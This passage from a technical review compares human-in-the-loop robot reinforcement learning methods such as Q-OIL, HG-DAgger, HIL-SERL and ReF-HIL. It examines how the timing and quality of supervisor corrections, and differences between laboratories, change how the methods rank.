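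Q-OIL ranked first. HG-DAgger learned something useful but fell behind because, according to Teegavarapu and colleagues, it copies imperfect corrections. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn either task within the limit, and HIL-SERL needed substantially more human effort than Q-OIL. On the longer task, Q-OIL learned faster and more consistently with its cloning term than without it.

Three of the six methods were closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term, and BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the takeover bonus set to zero. The other three were HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Sirius and PVP were tested only with simulated supervisors in this study, which included no method that ranks trajectories. Peng and colleagues had tested PVP with real drivers in 2023, but in driving tasks and against different methods, so their results can't show how it would rank against these six.

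The step limit also favoured methods that learn quickly at first. At ten commands a second, 8,000 steps is about 13 minutes of movement, far less than HIL-SERL had for most of its original tasks. HIL-SERL's failure here shows that it starts slowly with ordinary supervisors, but it might have caught up with more steps. A short test is still reasonable, because many users may find a method that needs several hours of close attention impractical.

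### How the simulated supervisor changes the order

Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the six-method comparison with three simulated supervisors. All three gave corrections of similar, mediocre quality, from policies that succeeded in roughly 50% to 70% of attempts. One supervisor took over at random times, one when the robot's current action was poor, and one when progress had dropped.

Changing the timing of takeovers changed how the methods ranked. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers and worse with action-based ones, which favoured HG-DAgger. This is likely because an action-based supervisor makes corrections exactly where the policy disagrees with the expert, much as DAgger's labelling does. Real people step in later and leave many small errors uncorrected, so a cloning method gets fewer of the labels it needs.

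To compare the orders, Teegavarapu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ methods,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress-based supervisor as under real people, a correlation of 1.0. The rankings under the other two supervisors matched the human one less closely. A rule can apparently mispredict most individual takeovers and still produce the right kind of training data on average.

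Random ordering would produce a perfect match only once in 720 times. However, the human order is uncertain because it rests on four people and includes two methods that barely learned. Swapping two neighbouring methods would lower the correlation to 0.94. The match also covers only the order of the methods, so success rates could still differ substantially between simulated and human supervision. The rule's developers fitted it to people supervising the same simulator, so it needs testing on other tasks before researchers can treat it as a general substitute for human supervisors.

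This dependence on the supervisor casts doubt on several earlier results. RLIF's large lead over HG-DAgger came from a supervisor that judged actions with an excellent value function. In the simulated tests for *MILE*, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF on all four tasks with data from 15 episodes. But the supervisor followed MILE's own probit model, so only MILE had a correct description of when the supervisor would step in. The cloning methods also became competitive on the task where they started with a few demonstrations. With a real person and a real robot arm, MILE kept its lead on the one task tested, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three attempts while the cloning methods struggled to improve.

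### How the quality of corrections changes the order

Teegavarapu and colleagues then kept the progress-based timing and varied the policy that supplied the corrections. They tested four levels of quality on three tasks, with three training runs each. The table shows how often the correcting policy itself succeeded:

| Quality of corrections | Lifting a block | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut |
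|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HG-DAgger was competitive only at the highest level of teacher skill, and Q-OIL's lead was largest at the lowest. Imitation's main weakness is its dependence on the teacher's skill, which an experiment with a perfect teacher can't reveal.

Two results from other researchers fit this pattern. Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator train a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps and the unskilled one 125. After an hour, SiLRI succeeded in about 74% of attempts across the two operators and HG-DAgger in 63%, but HG-DAgger's results varied much more, with a lower bound of 40%. Each method had only one run per operator. On a second task, hanging up a decorative knot, which is hard for people too, HG-DAgger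 learned quickly at first, but its success rate then fell to 40% during training as poor corrections accumulated.

Zhang and colleagues found another way to separate the timing of interventions from their quality. In their simulated tasks, real people decided when to step in, and a trained policy then made the correction. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, which weights each action it clones by a critic's estimate of how good it is, matched the best final success rates. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reliable corrections. On the two harder tasks, their own method, GAINS, was clearly ahead. GAINS estimates the whole range of outcomes an action might have instead of the average, and picks actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. On a box-arranging task, it reached 94% success, ahead of RLIF by 44%, HIL-SERL by 67% and Sirius by 75%.

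GAINS may have led partly because the corrections suited it better than its rivals. For the two harder tasks, Zhang and colleagues had trained the correcting policy with GAINS, because a standard algorithm learned those tasks too slowly.

The same experiments support a concern about learning from takeovers alone. Zhang and colleagues had given RLIF a reward for success to make the comparison fairer. When they removed it on a cabinet-opening task, RLIF did as well as it had with the reward for the first 3,000 steps, then deteriorated rapidly because it had learned to avoid takeovers with nothing to guide it towards the goal. *OHP-RL* reports that HACO, which also ignores the task reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of attempts on three real tasks.

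### ReF-HIL: human values as a floor

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is designed to use human success without copying every human action. It starts from the observation that a critic with a sparse reward undervalues the early steps of a task for a long time, because value spreads back from success only gradually. ReF-HIL trains a second set of critics, mainly on successful human demonstrations and on takeovers that the person continued to the end. These critics supply a reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$ and a reference value $I(s)$ for the person's way of doing the task.

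The main critic has its own estimate $B(s)$ for the same reference action. Training penalises it only when it is too low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{floor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; I(s) - B(s)\big)^2\right]$$

If the reference value is 0.6 and the critic's estimate is 0.4, the penalty is 0.04. If the estimate is 0.8, there is no penalty, so the robot can still learn to do better than the person. Another loss ranks up to ten robot steps before each takeover below the reference action. In the can episode, those would be exactly steps 16 to 25. As with EIL, the window length is fixed in advance.

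The second part, the *Human Action Fence*, is a region around the actions that people took in similar states. Inside it, the policy follows the critic, with no penalty for departing from the human action. Outside it, the critic's estimate is always lower than the value of the reference action and falls further with distance, which steers the policy back.

An experiment on a real robot arm compared ReF-HIL with three other methods. All four started with the same 20 demonstrations, and each final policy made 60 attempts at each task without human help.

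| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branched cable | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Its lead on the last three tasks is far too large to come from luck in the tests. But the published margins of error describe repeated tests of one policy, not repeated training, so they don't show how often training would turn out this well. People also marked states from which the robot could no longer recover, and ReF-HIL received this information while the other methods had no way to use it.

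Removing parts of the method gives some idea of which ones mattered. On the cable task, success fell from 95.0% to 46.7% without the value reference and to about 77% without the fence. Adding a cloning penalty inside the fence left the robot at only 45% success after 70 minutes, compared with 90% for the normal version. This agrees with the other evidence that cloning helps early and hinders later, although each version was trained only once. On the gear task, removing the fence raised success to 100%.

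### The same methods in different laboratories

HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL now serve as standard opponents, so it is possible to see how they perform when different groups run them. The figures below are average success rates on real robots, with equal weight for each task:

| Whose experiment | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, four assembly tasks (2024) | 38% | 100% | not tested | 100% |
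| SiLRI, four tasks (2025) | 72% | 42% | 88% | 88% |
| OHP-RL, three tasks (2026) | 34% | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| ReF-HIL, five tasks (2026) | 42% | 5% | 20% | 96% |

In every row, the group's own method has the best result. HIL-SERL drops from 100% in its developers' tests to 5% in another laboratory, and SiLRI drops from 88% to 20%. The tasks, robots and training times differ, so these aren't repetitions of one experiment. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers are better at tuning and supervising their own method than other groups' methods, and if they choose tasks on which their method helps.

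Pushing a T-shaped block is the closest thing to a shared test. Zhao and colleagues found that SiLRI outperformed HG-DAgger, but HG-DAgger was well ahead in the ReF-HIL experiments. HIL-SERL came last of the three in both sets of experiments.

HIL-SERL's weak results probably all come from having too much to explore in the time allowed. In *BEE*, HIL-SERL scored 0% with a fixed budget of robot data and without the pretrained model that BEE used. The operator had to stay in control for almost the entire episode, so the robot hardly practised on its own.

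The supervisors are also an unusual group. Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited people who already knew how to control a robot remotely, and Zhao and colleagues gave their operators written rules for when to step in. These supervisors may help a method learn in ways that ordinary users wouldn't. The novices in the tunnel study acted early, often without improving the outcome, yet rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8. A learning algorithm therefore can't rely on novices to know when their corrections are poor.
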